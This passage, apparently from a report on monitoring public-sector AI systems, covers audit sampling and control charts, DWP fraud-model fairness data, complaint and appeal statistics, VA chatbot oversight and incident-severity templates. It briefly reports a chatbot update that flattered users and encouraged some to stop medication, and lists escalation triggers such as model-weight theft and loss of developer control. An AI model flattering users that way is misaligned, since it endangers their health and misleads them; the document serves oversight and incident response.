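Governments run random checks on a large scale. DWP samples benefit payments every year to estimate fraud and error, including underpayments. The 2025–26 samples covered benefits that made up 91% of spending, according to the *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026) by the NAO, the UK's public spending auditor. But those samples don't give a precise figure for the advances that the model screens. Beyond the Vote (2026) quotes a letter in which Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told MPs that the department had no "formal random enquiry programme" for them. He put the fraud in 2024–25 at between nothing and £60 million, which is too wide a range for anyone to calculate how much fraud the model misses.

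### How many decisions to audit

Suppose a system makes 20,000 decisions a month and had a 2% error rate when the agency approved it. If that rate hasn't changed, staff who audit 300 decisions a month should find about six errors. Some months they will find four or nine by chance, so they need a limit on the error count that chance alone seldom reaches.

The standard control chart for proportions, described in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, sets that limit three standard deviations above the expected rate p, at p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases. Here the limit is 0.02 + 3√(0.02 × 0.98/300), or 4.4%. That is 13.3 errors in 300 cases, so 14 errors trigger the alarm.

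If the true error rate then doubles to 4%, the average audit finds 12 errors, which is still under the limit. The chance of finding the 14 or more errors that trigger an alarm is 0.32 in any month, so the agency will wait 3.2 months on average, with about a one in ten chance of six months passing without an alarm. The fault causes 400 extra wrong decisions each month (2% of 20,000), or about 1,260 on average by the time the alarm sounds.

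With 1,200 audits a month, the limit falls to 3.2%, or 39 errors, and the doubled rate is well above it. The chance of an alarm in any given month rises to 0.92, and the extra wrong decisions fall to about 430. At half an hour per audit, the 900 additional audits would require about three full-time staff.

Changing the rule is cheaper than hiring auditors. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) explains that researchers usually judge control charts by the average time before a false alarm and the average time taken to detect a real change. The table compares four rules on both measures.

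| Audits a month | Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after the error rate doubles | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14 errors (three standard deviations) | 25 years | 3.2 months | 1,260 |
| 300 | Running total | 17 years | 2.3 months | 930 |
| 300 | 11 errors (two standard deviations) | 2 years | 1.5 months | 610 |
| 1,200 | 39 errors (three standard deviations) | 31 years | 1.1 months | 430 |

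The running total is a simple version of a method called CUSUM, which *WATCH* (2025) adapts for monitoring AI models. Each month, staff add the number of errors above nine or subtract the number below nine, but never let the total fall below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches five. If audits find 11 errors one month and 13 the next, the total rises from zero to six and sets off the alarm, although neither month reaches 14 errors.

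For most agencies, the 11-error limit seems best. It halves the harm done before the alarm without requiring more audits, though it produces one false alarm every two years. The three-standard-deviation convention comes from manufacturing, where stopping a production line is expensive. But if an alarm only requires staff to examine recent decisions more closely, a false one takes a few days' work.

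These figures assume that the fault starts at the beginning of a month and that auditors finish by the end of it. Every month of delay adds 400 wrong decisions. The figures also assume that the 2% baseline is right. If the agency got it by finding six errors in one sample of 300, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%, and the system may have been faulty from the start. A baseline sample of 3,000 would narrow the uncertainty to about half a percentage point either way. Auditors should decide each case before they see the system's answer, since people who see it first tend to agree with it.

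### Error rates by group

The overall error rate can hide a fault that affects only some people. A group that makes up 5% of cases has 1,000 of the 20,000 decisions but only about 15 of the 300 audits. If the error rate doubles to 4% for that group alone, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.1%. The monthly chance of reaching the 14 errors that trigger an alarm is then about 0.005, barely more than the 0.003 chance of a false alarm.

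Looking at the 15 cases separately hardly helps, because the expected number of errors among them rises only from 0.3 to 0.6. An alarm set to go off at two errors would catch the change in about 12% of months, so the average wait would be more than eight months. It would also go off in about 3.5% of months when nothing had changed.

To get back to a chance of about 0.3 a month, staff have to audit around 300 of the group's 1,000 cases. An ordinary random sample would need 6,000 audits to include that many, so it makes sense to sample the group separately. Staff must then count the group at its true 5% share when they calculate the overall error rate. If the group has only 50 cases a month, they can audit all of them and combine the results from several months.

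DWP's assessment of its advances model is one of the few published examples of monitoring by group that includes figures. For each group, it reports how often the model referred people to staff and how often those referrals were correct, meaning staff then refused the advance. Each figure is a ratio to a comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
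|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group were correct little more than half as often as its referrals of the younger group. DWP concluded that the model performed worse than it would expect for some age groups. DWP urged caution about the figure of 49 for the oldest group, which made up 0.1% of the data.

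Whether the model treated nationalities fairly depends on how one defines fairness. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, which suggests that the model was equally accurate for both. But since it referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, their requests were also at least 2.27 times as likely to be referred by mistake. An agency that wants to know whom a system harms should also publish how often each group's requests are mistakenly referred.

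DWP treats a disparity as a good sign if the model refers one group more often than another and is also correct about that group more often, or if both rates are lower. This test seems too lenient. Couples pass it even though the model was correct about them only about a quarter as often as about single claimants, because it also referred them less often.

In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, reported that DWP had shown it enough to be assured that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the same model (IMA, 2026). Even if that is true, the disparity may still exist, because other facts about a claim can be linked to nationality. Detecting it therefore requires measuring the model's results, not just inspecting its list of inputs.

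DWP could not check most legally protected characteristics because too few of the people the model flagged had answered its optional equality questions. It requires a response rate of at least 70%. It could check age because everyone gives a date of birth. There were also few confirmed cases. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, over three years staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, or fewer than 200 a month. With these cases split across six age groups, a yearly comparison would be much more reliable than a monthly one.

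A mistaken referral causes fairly mild harm in this case. DWP found that advances staff approved after a referral typically arrived one day later than those nobody had stopped. DWP kept the model running and decided to retrain it. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis had also found significant disparities, including by age and nationality, and had reported "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

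The department is now testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November. The department says staff will make all the decisions. A review of an existing claim may affect people differently from a check on an advance, so the figures above can't serve as a baseline for the new model.

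### Chatbots and other generative systems

When a system writes text, as a chatbot does, a log can rarely record whether the output was right or wrong, so someone has to read it. Staff can check a random sample of transcripts against the current rules, which is the nearest equivalent of the audit sample. They should draw extra transcripts on subjects where a wrong answer would do the most harm, such as filing deadlines, and remove personal details where they can. A transcript shows what the chatbot told a claimant but not whether the claimant relied on it, so for serious errors staff will also need to check the claimant's case file.

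Reading conversations is slow, so many organisations use a second model to grade the first model's output. The grader can cover every conversation, but it also makes mistakes, particularly if it is similar to the first model or uses the same outdated rule. Human checks can correct for this. Suppose a grader marks 400 of 10,000 answers as wrong, and staff read 200 of those and 200 of the answers it passed. They find that 150 of the first 200 and four of the second 200 are wrong. The estimated total is 75% of 400 plus 2% of 9,600, or 492 wrong answers, including 192 that the grader missed.

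Because this estimate rests on only four errors, the true number of missed answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 480, so staff should spend most of their reading time on answers that the grader passed. Researchers are developing more formal versions of this correction. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes one, called PPRM, that combines synthetic labels with true ones to bound a system's error rate as it runs.

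Testers can also catch occasional errors by asking the same question repeatedly. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline 5% of the time, a tester who asks once will probably miss the error, but one who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands chatbots recommend, also uses repeated runs to check whether answers change over time. It splits the runs into an earlier and a later period and applies three statistical tests for a difference, correcting for the number of tests. It also calls for recording the model's version with every question.

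An agency could do the same each week with a few dozen questions whose answers its lawyers have approved, and so detect a vendor's unannounced update within days. The agency would still need the transcript sample, because the fixed questions will not cover everything the public asks.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is the broadest official survey of these problems so far. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that the team held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 participants from the NIST AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way, which produced six categories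 of monitoring. The last column of the table adds an example for a benefits system.

| Category | NIST's question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Errors in the audit sample |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Hours offline, lost documents |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Staff override rate |
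| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Unusual searches by staff |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Share of refusal letters that explain how to appeal |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Evictions after stopped payments |

The categories are a useful checklist, particularly for an agency that monitors only whether its system is online, but the agency would still have to choose its measures and set the limits. Rao and colleagues aimed to document difficulties, and they focus on generative AI. Participants said they lacked agreed baselines, good data on correct answers, and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review.

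One participant complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The organisers took this remark from their notes because they did not record the sessions, and a single remark can't show how many agencies lack a plan. But other participants asked who was responsible for fixing incidents and who could act on a finding, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of guidance on reporting and responding to incidents as a general gap.

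Under *Statement 38* of Australia's government standard for AI, agencies must test systems periodically after deployment, monitor performance and drift against predefined metrics, and have a clear framework for managing issues. They must also make sure operators understand when, why and how to intervene.

An agency can address the participant's complaint by writing the first steps to take next to each limit. For the audit described above, the entry might name the person who receives the alarm and give that person a week to read the wrong decisions for anything they have in common and to have staff audit another 900 decisions from the same month. If the error rate really has doubled, the larger sample will exceed its limit of 31 errors about four times in five.

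## Detecting harm through complaints, appeals and staff reports

An auditor who rechecks a decision usually works from the same file as the system. If that file lists the wages of someone else with the claimant's name, the system will refuse the claim and the auditor will count the refusal as correct. The claimant knows at once that something is wrong. Complaints, appeals and staff reports supply facts that the agency's records lack, and they can expose kinds of failure that nobody thought to measure.

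Even large technology companies depend on such reports. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. This was partly because 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Such monitors can count failed requests, but they would count a fluent wrong answer as a success, and users often reported bad output.

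Sidhu and colleagues quote the 38.3% as evidence of gaps in automated monitoring. But the figure comes from one company, Microsoft, and the people who reported the incidents include its engineers as well as customers. Only 14.5% of the serious incidents involved bad output, while the rest were mostly slow services and failed deployments. A benefits agency therefore can't use the figure to estimate what share of wrongful refusals its monitors will miss.

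### How a complaint gets lost

Suppose a fraud detection system wrongly flags a claimant and her payments stop. Her complaint needs to reach the official responsible for the system, but it can get lost at several points.

When an agency writes to a claimant that it has reviewed her claim, without mentioning software, she complains about a missing payment, not about AI. The agency can name the system in its notices, but it shouldn't rely on claimants to repeat the name, because staff can look it up from the case number if the logs record it.

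A clerk who takes a complaint by phone picks a complaint type, such as "late payment" or "staff conduct", from a list. If the form has no field for the AI system involved, the clerk has nowhere to record its link to the complaint. It is better to fill in this field automatically, since a busy clerk will often leave it blank.

A caseworker who sees that a claim is honest can restore the payments and close the complaint without fixing the fault that stopped them. Some complaint channels are designed to handle cases one at a time. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank or lender to the company, which must respond. Academics who analysed these complaints collectively found worrying trends, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that has come from the complaints taken together (*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment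 Evaluation*, 2025). Tribunals also ruled against individual Robodebt debts, but the scheme kept running.

Finally, someone has to count complaints across the whole agency. If 10% of the 1,980 honest people flagged each month complain, and the agency has 40 local offices, each office receives about five complaints. No local manager would see a pattern in so few, but a central analyst who sorted all 198 by system and model version might.

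US health authorities use the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Dai and colleagues propose something similar for AI. People would report specific experiences with a named system, and an administrator would combine the reports over time and act on certain results.

Without a channel for collecting and counting complaints, a problem may have to go viral before anyone deals with it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and encouraged some to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on Twitter, where likes and reposts indicated how many people shared them, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. A few hundred people whose pensions were wrongly stopped are unlikely to attract that much attention.

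### What appeals reveal

A successful appeal is stronger evidence than a complaint, because someone with authority has examined the decision and found it wrong. But most people never appeal. Suppose a system makes 10,000 wrong decisions. If 5% of the people affected appeal and 60% of those win, the agency learns of 300 errors and misses the other 9,700, including 200 that people appealed unsuccessfully.

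The number of successful appeals can also change even if the system hasn't changed. If the agency moves the paragraph on appeal rights to the back of its letter, fewer people will appeal and the count will fall. The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is less sensitive to this. To calculate it, the agency must also count appeals against correct decisions. Suppose the system makes 100,000 adverse decisions in total, and people appeal 1% of the correct ones and lose.

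| | Wrong decisions | Appeals | Successful appeals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 10,000 | 1,400 | 300 | 21% |
| Half as many people appeal | 10,000 | 700 | 150 | 21% |
| Errors double | 20,000 | 1,800 | 600 | 33% |
| Errors double and half as many people appeal | 20,000 | 900 | 300 | 33% |

An agency that tracked only the number of successful appeals would see 300 in both the first and last rows and conclude that nothing had changed, although the system was harming twice as many people in the last. It would also see the second row as an improvement, although the harm was the same as in the first.

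The overturn rate differs from the error rate because people are more likely to appeal against a wrong decision. In the first row, the overturn rate is 21% although only 10% of decisions are wrong. The rate can also rise because a new fee discourages weak appeals or a tribunal becomes more generous. An agency can hide a problem by conceding strong appeals before the hearing. If it concedes 200 of the 300 successful appeals in the first row and leaves them out of its statistics, the rate drops to 8%. Staff should count a concession as an overturned decision.

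When the rate rises, staff can read the successful appeals to see what they have in common, then audit a random sample to estimate how many people the fault has affected.

### Testing whether one group complains more than its share

Complaints can also show that a system harms one group more than others, even if nobody knows how many people it has harmed in total. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) test whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the people who use the system, where β is a factor the administrator chooses.

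Reports arrive one at a time, and if staff rerun an ordinary significance test after each one, the overall risk of a false alarm grows. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which keep that risk below a chosen limit however often staff check.

Suppose people over 55 make up 20% of claimants and β is 1.5, so the test is whether they send more than 30% of complaints. Staff start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 5/3 for each complaint from someone over 55 and by 5/7 for each complaint from anyone else. If the true share is 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 5/3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it will ever reach 200 is at most 1 in 200. Staff who test ten groups and set the alarm at 200 for each therefore have at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. If people over 55 actually send 50% of complaints, their score will typically reach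 200 after about 60 complaints in total. In the published method, the multipliers adapt as reports come in, since nobody knows the true share beforehand.

An alarm shows that a group complains more than its share, but the group may suffer more harm or may just be more likely to report it. Dai and colleagues address this by explicitly assuming a limit on the group's reporting rate. If the group makes at most b times as many reports per harmful event as the average, its risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. For example, if people over 55 report harmful events at no more than 1.25 times the average rate, an alarm at β = 1.5 means that their risk of harm is at least 1.2 times the average.

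Staff can't work out b from the reports alone. For a government agency, the more worrying possibility is a group that complains too little. If people who fear officials or can't read the letters suffer twice the harm but report it half as readily, their share of complaints will look normal. The test also misses harm that falls equally on everyone, and it requires data on the makeup of the whole user population, which the UK's Department for Work and Pensions lacked for most protected characteristics.

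The method did well on real vaccine data. Dai and colleagues ran the tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, keeping the reports in their original order. With 29 groups and β = 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. However, the researchers had an advantage because they already knew to look for myocarditis.

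The second trial used actual mortgage refusals from 2019 at three large US lenders, but the researchers had to simulate the complaints. They defined harm as a refusal to someone whose debts were low relative to income. With 115 groups and β = 1.2, the betting test needed 638 complaints on average to flag a group when applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. The first group it flagged had, on average, 1.7 times the usual rate of such refusals. With β raised to 1.8, the test needed about 16,400 complaints. A faster test with a weaker guarantee sometimes performed badly. When the applicants in the worst financial position complained most and β was 1.6, it flagged a group after 271 complaints on average, but the flagged groups had only 1.05 times the usual rate.

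Many agencies won't receive 638 complaints about one system in a year, so they would do better to test a few broad groups and start with a low β. They can then retest the same reports at higher values of β without invalidating the result.

### Chatbots in clinical use at Veterans Affairs

Complaints, appeals and staff reports can reveal harms caused by AI only if someone can tell which ones involve AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a large, established system for reporting medical errors, but could not use it to find errors involving its chatbots.

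VA lets staff use patient information with two general-purpose chatbots, its own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician pastes in clinical information with an instruction and can copy the chatbot's text into the patient's health record. The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) began a review in October 2025 and issued a warning before finishing it. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memorandum of 15 January, reported that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. It also reported that leaders had introduced the chatbots for clinical use without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety, the health service's own safety office.

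VA OIG published its full findings on 11 June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). VA could not measure how widely clinicians used the chatbots, so investigators examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with colleagues. They classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for drafting notes and 17 for summarising care. Because staff chose which prompts to share, the sample shows what they used the tools for but not how often.

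VA did not classify either chatbot as high-impact AI, the federal category that requires safeguards. It did classify Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact, although most of the shared clinical prompts had the chatbots do a similar job. VA used the label often, applying it to 215 of the 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*.

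In interviews with investigators, VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility. VA OIG called the comparison flawed because a search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text, such as the record of a patient's visit. After the January memorandum, a VA official also told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians used AI only as support and that staff always made the decisions about care.

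That defence assumes that clinicians catch the errors before they sign. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations, some real and some scripted. It found 618 errors in the 565 resulting notes, counting only those that two AI models had tried and failed to refute. Omissions affected 15.4% of notes, and a tired doctor can easily miss an omission because there is no wrong sentence to notice. In one consultation, two products recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

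VA OIG cites a study with lower figures, in which AI left out 3.5% of sentences containing relevant clinical information. The difference is smaller than it looks because this rate is per sentence, and one note has many sentences. Neither study tested VA's chatbots, and VA had no comparable figures.

VA staff report medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VA shares with the Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year but had no field for AI. Investigators searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence that the chatbots were safe, because if a chatbot left an allergy out of a note and the patient received the wrong drug, the patient safety manager might record a medication error without knowing that a chatbot was involved. In 2025 the patient safety centre had asked the Defense Health Agency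 to add AI to the list of causes, but no formal decision followed.

VA also did not label notes written with AI, so even if a clinician had clearly reported a chatbot error, investigators could not have listed the other patients whose notes were written with the same tool. A useful label would give the tool, its version, the date and the clinician who checked the text. An AI scribe built into the record system could add this label automatically. For text pasted from a separate chatbot, the clinician would have to tick a box, or staff would have to match the chatbot's logs to the records.

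Labels would also let staff apply the share test to notes. If 20% of notes carry an AI label but 50% of reported medication errors involve labelled notes, the tool needs investigation. Clinicians may be using it for more complicated patients, so staff would have to compare similar cases before concluding that it caused the errors.

VA OIG recommended that the health service do three things:

- define the permitted clinical uses of the chatbots, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks
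- evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for high-impact AI to the chatbots
- bring AI risks into its existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report them

The under secretary for health, John Bartrum, agreed with the first recommendation in principle and with the other two outright, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. After the January memorandum, VA leaders had given the patient safety centre a place on an AI assessment subcommittee, and the centre planned to add an AI category in a coming update of the reporting system. VA also promised guidance on testing and monitoring general-purpose AI tools in clinical settings.

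FedScoop reported that Bartrum has since resigned (*VA health secretary quits less than a year into tenure*) and that John Figueroa became acting head of the health service in July. VA's chief technology and AI officer had already announced his departure in March, according to Bureaucracy Times (*The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines*, 2026). Robles reported in September that VA is gradually expanding its AI scribe (*VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, 2026), so more AI-drafted notes will enter patients' records. This makes the labels and the new reporting category more urgent.

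### Protecting staff who report problems

VA's planned guidance will include penalties for inappropriate use of generative AI. The penalties may be justified, but they could discourage staff from reporting problems. A nurse who reports that a chatbot left an allergy out of a note might have to admit to using it in a way the rules forbid.

VA OIG cites guidance calling for "voluntary, blinded reporting" of AI safety events from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. An agency could do this by having staff send reports to an office outside their chain of command, which would remove the reporter's name before passing the report to the system's owner. Confidential reports are more useful than fully anonymous ones because the office can ask the reporter follow-up questions. The agency should also promise not to punish staff for honest mistakes they disclose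 this way, though the promise need not cover deliberate misuse.

Most staff stay silent even when reporting is easy. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that doctors in a large US hospital system sent from inside an AI scribe app. They found only 467 comments across 50,123 patient visits. Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent none and one sent 151, almost a third of the total. Of the safety-related comments, 18.5% concerned medication errors, such as wrong doses.

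As Dai and colleagues point out, a doctor may correct an error in an AI-drafted note without reporting it, so a lack of reports doesn't mean the notes were safe. An agency can find some of these unreported corrections by keeping both the AI's draft and the version the clinician signed. A sudden increase in corrections to drug doses would then show up even if nobody filed a report.

### The objection that open channels bring noise

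In the Microsoft data, 6.6% of human reports about generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of monitor alerts. But Chen and colleagues also found that staff had to reassign 14.3% of human-reported incidents to another team, compared with 9.3% of those reported by monitors, and that human-reported incidents took longer to resolve. Many of the people reporting were engineers, so a benefits agency that opens a channel to the public should expect a larger share of mistaken or irrelevant reports.

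Irrelevant complaints can greatly increase the number of complaints the statistical test needs. Suppose half of all complaints in the over-55 example are irrelevant and come from every age group in proportion to its size. The share from people over 55 then falls from 50% to 35%. The irrelevant complaints won't cause a false alarm, but even with ideal bets the test now needs about 900 complaints instead of 60. Lowering β to 1.2 reduces this to about 170. If staff remove the irrelevant complaints first, the test again needs only about 60 relevant ones, or 120 complaints in all before sorting. Sorting is therefore well worth the staff time, but staff should not discard complaints merely because they seem unlikely to be true.

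Prolific reporters can also distort the counts. In the hospital study, one group of comments, about sleep medicine, seemed to come largely from a single specialist, so the number of comments did not show that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine. Staff should count how many different people report a problem as well as the total number of reports.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the developers of Hyperscribe, an AI documentation tool, sorted reports from users. They linked each of 107 comments to an internal investigation and assigned it one of six outcomes. Some comments led to a fix, while others requested new features or came from clinicians who had misunderstood how the tool worked. Roughly eight comments arrived each week over about three months, which a small team can handle. The developers had not yet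 found the cause of one problem that needed longer investigation, the mixing of data between patients.

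## Severity levels, escalation and reporting deadlines

Once staff have sorted a report, someone has to give the incident a severity level, a grade of how serious it is that determines who must be told and how quickly. Escalation means passing the incident to people with more authority or to an outside body. Without severity levels, whoever took the complaint decides how serious it is, and a clerk who finds 50 wrong fraud flags may reasonably think the flags can wait until the monthly meeting.

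### Virginia's levels and clock

The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* is a model plan for state agencies. It counts as an incident any event that compromises an AI system's security, accuracy, legal compliance or proper functioning, and any unauthorised use of personal information through AI. The system's owner chooses one of three levels within the first hour, using these sample conditions:

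| Level | Personal information exposed to an unauthorised AI system | Accuracy and operation | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | 100 or more people | Significantly inaccurate automated decisions about benefits, rights or safety | A vendor's breach of contract exposes state data; a violation of the state's data practices act that the attorney general must hear about |
| 2, high | 10 to 99 people | Significantly inaccurate output that staff catch before it affects decisions | Unauthorised access to a system that holds personal information; reuse of data for AI without proper notice or consent |
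| 3, medium | 1 to 9 people | Minor inaccuracies that staff find and correct; a breakdown that involves no personal information | Breaches of procedure that expose no data |

Staff who suspect an incident must tell the system's owner at once and keep the evidence. The owner leads the response and informs management. An engineer looks for drift or bias in the model and makes the technical fixes. The agency's data governance officer works out which notices the law requires and approves letters to the people affected. The security officer works with the state's IT agency, the lawyers deal with the attorney general when necessary, and a communications manager handles the press. The state's chief data officer, who is outside the agency, advises on level 1 and 2 incidents.

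| Time limit | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Tell the owner, stop the system if possible where it is causing material harm, save the evidence, choose a level |
| 4 hours | Convene the response team, establish the scope, contain the harm |
| 24 to 48 hours | Notify the people and offices concerned |
| 5 business days | Complete the investigation, including the root cause |
| 10 business days | Correct the data, reverse wrong decisions if needed, fix or disable the model |
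| 20 business days | Review how the response went |

The notification deadline depends on the event. The agency has 48 hours to tell people that inaccurate AI-generated personal information affected decisions. It has 24 hours to report a security breach to the state's security centre, or a violation of the data practices act to the chief data officer and the attorney general.

The template does not specify when the first hour begins. The safest choice is the moment any member of staff notices the problem. Otherwise, if a report sits in a shared mailbox over the weekend, the hour does not begin until Monday. Burroughs's *AI Incident Response Plan Form*, the record that goes with the template, has separate boxes for when the incident occurred and when someone discovered it. The form also includes the system's version, which the San José evidence log omits, and the reason existing controls did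 not prevent the incident. It has a box for the number of people affected but none for the number of wrong decisions.

All three severity levels have the same deadlines, with five business days to find the root cause and ten to put things right. Ten days is ample for 50 applications, which take about four hours to recheck at five minutes each. But a faulty version might score 30,000 claims in nine days, and rechecking those would take 2,500 hours, or 67 people working full-time for the week between the two deadlines. An agency with a fault that size should treat day ten as the deadline for a plan with dates, and start with the people who have lost money. Five days to find a root cause also looks tight, since Brennen warns that it can take weeks.

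### Grading 50 wrong fraud flags

In one of the template's examples, a fraud model flags 50 legitimate benefit applications as high-risk, delaying them. The template grades this level 2, which seems inconsistent with its conditions. Level 2 covers output that is "significantly inaccurate but caught before affecting decisions", but these applications were already delayed when staff noticed the error. Level 1 seems to fit better, since it covers "automated decisions affecting citizen benefits, rights, or safety with significant inaccuracy". The first action in the example is to halt automated actions based on the scores, so the software was apparently acting on them without waiting for a person.

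Level 1 seems the better grade whenever a hold stops money that people live on, because the hold can leave an applicant unable to pay the rent, just as a refusal would. There is a case for level 2, since nobody had refused the 50 applications and a delay is arguably not a decision. The template also leaves "significant inaccuracy" undefined, and 50 wrong flags would be an error rate of 0.05% if the model screened 100,000 applications but 25% if it screened 200.

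The example may lean towards level 2 because its figure of 50 falls within that level's band of 10 to 99 people, although the band applies to exposed personal information. The template has no equivalent count for wrong decisions, probably because the scale grew out of rules for data breaches.

Under this template, giving an incident the wrong grade would make little difference. At level 1, the owner immediately calls the data governance officer, the security officer and the lawyers, and should consider hourly updates to management. At any level, the same people join the response team within four hours. The grade therefore changes only the first three hours or so, and neither level requires anyone to tell the head of the agency. An agency that adopts the template could make the levels matter more by naming a senior official for level 1. It should also add a rule that the highest level that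 fits applies, and have the owner reconsider the grade each time the number of people affected changes.

### The GovAI Coalition's levels

The GovAI Coalition's template, in the City of San José version, also has three levels, but its level 1 is the least serious, while Virginia's is the most serious. A city and a state office that share a system should therefore describe severity to each other in words such as "critical" rather than by number.

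| Level | Typical incident | Who manages it | What moves it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Minor or sporadic errors that affect no area of anyone's livelihood | Response team and system owner | The system affects livelihood, grows increasingly inaccurate or looks due for retirement |
| 2, medium | Frequent errors or periodic gaps in human oversight, usually in a non-critical area such as recreation | Response team and chief information officer | The system fails or affects a critical area of livelihood |
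| 3, high | Major errors, bias or failed oversight, usually with clear evidence of harm to civil rights, healthcare or employment | Executive office, department head, elected officials, lawyers, press office and others | Already the top level |

The Coalition does not list benefits among its examples of critical areas, but they presumably belong there because they pay for food and rent. The 50 wrong fraud flags would then be level 3, and elected officials would help manage the incident. However, a single wrong refusal of benefits could also be level 3, because the level does not depend on how many people are affected. Officials who receive level 3 alerts every week will soon stop reading them. In its template, the Coalition tells agencies to create their own risk matrix, so it evidently expects them to add some thresholds.

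The template also sets no deadlines. The first round of notifications begins when the team lead declares an incident, and a second can follow once staff have contained the problem and determined the initial cause. The template doesn't specify who belongs in the second round. If the department head does, weeks could pass before anyone who controls a budget learns that people are missing payments.

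An agency could combine the two templates by considering what people stand to lose, as the Coalition's does, and setting deadlines, as Virginia's does. For example, it could put any fault that stops payments, leads to an accusation or affects medical care at the top level if ten or more people have experienced it, and one level lower if fewer have. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, but a clerk can apply it quickly.

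### A stress test of escalation criteria

Few researchers have checked whether criteria like these pick out the right incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a framework from existing AI laws and from rules in fields such as public health and banking, then applied it to ten documented incidents. The framework is used to decide whether an incident needs an international response, so it is less relevant to decisions within an agency, such as whether a benefits office should notify its director immediately. Its three outcomes are "escalate", which means that countries need to coordinate; "alert", which means that they should share information or offer support; and "discard", which means that no international response is necessary.

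An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military use, remove the incident from scope?
3. Is it one of a few events that always escalate, such as help with a chemical or biological weapon, theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
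5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-point severity scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Did permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
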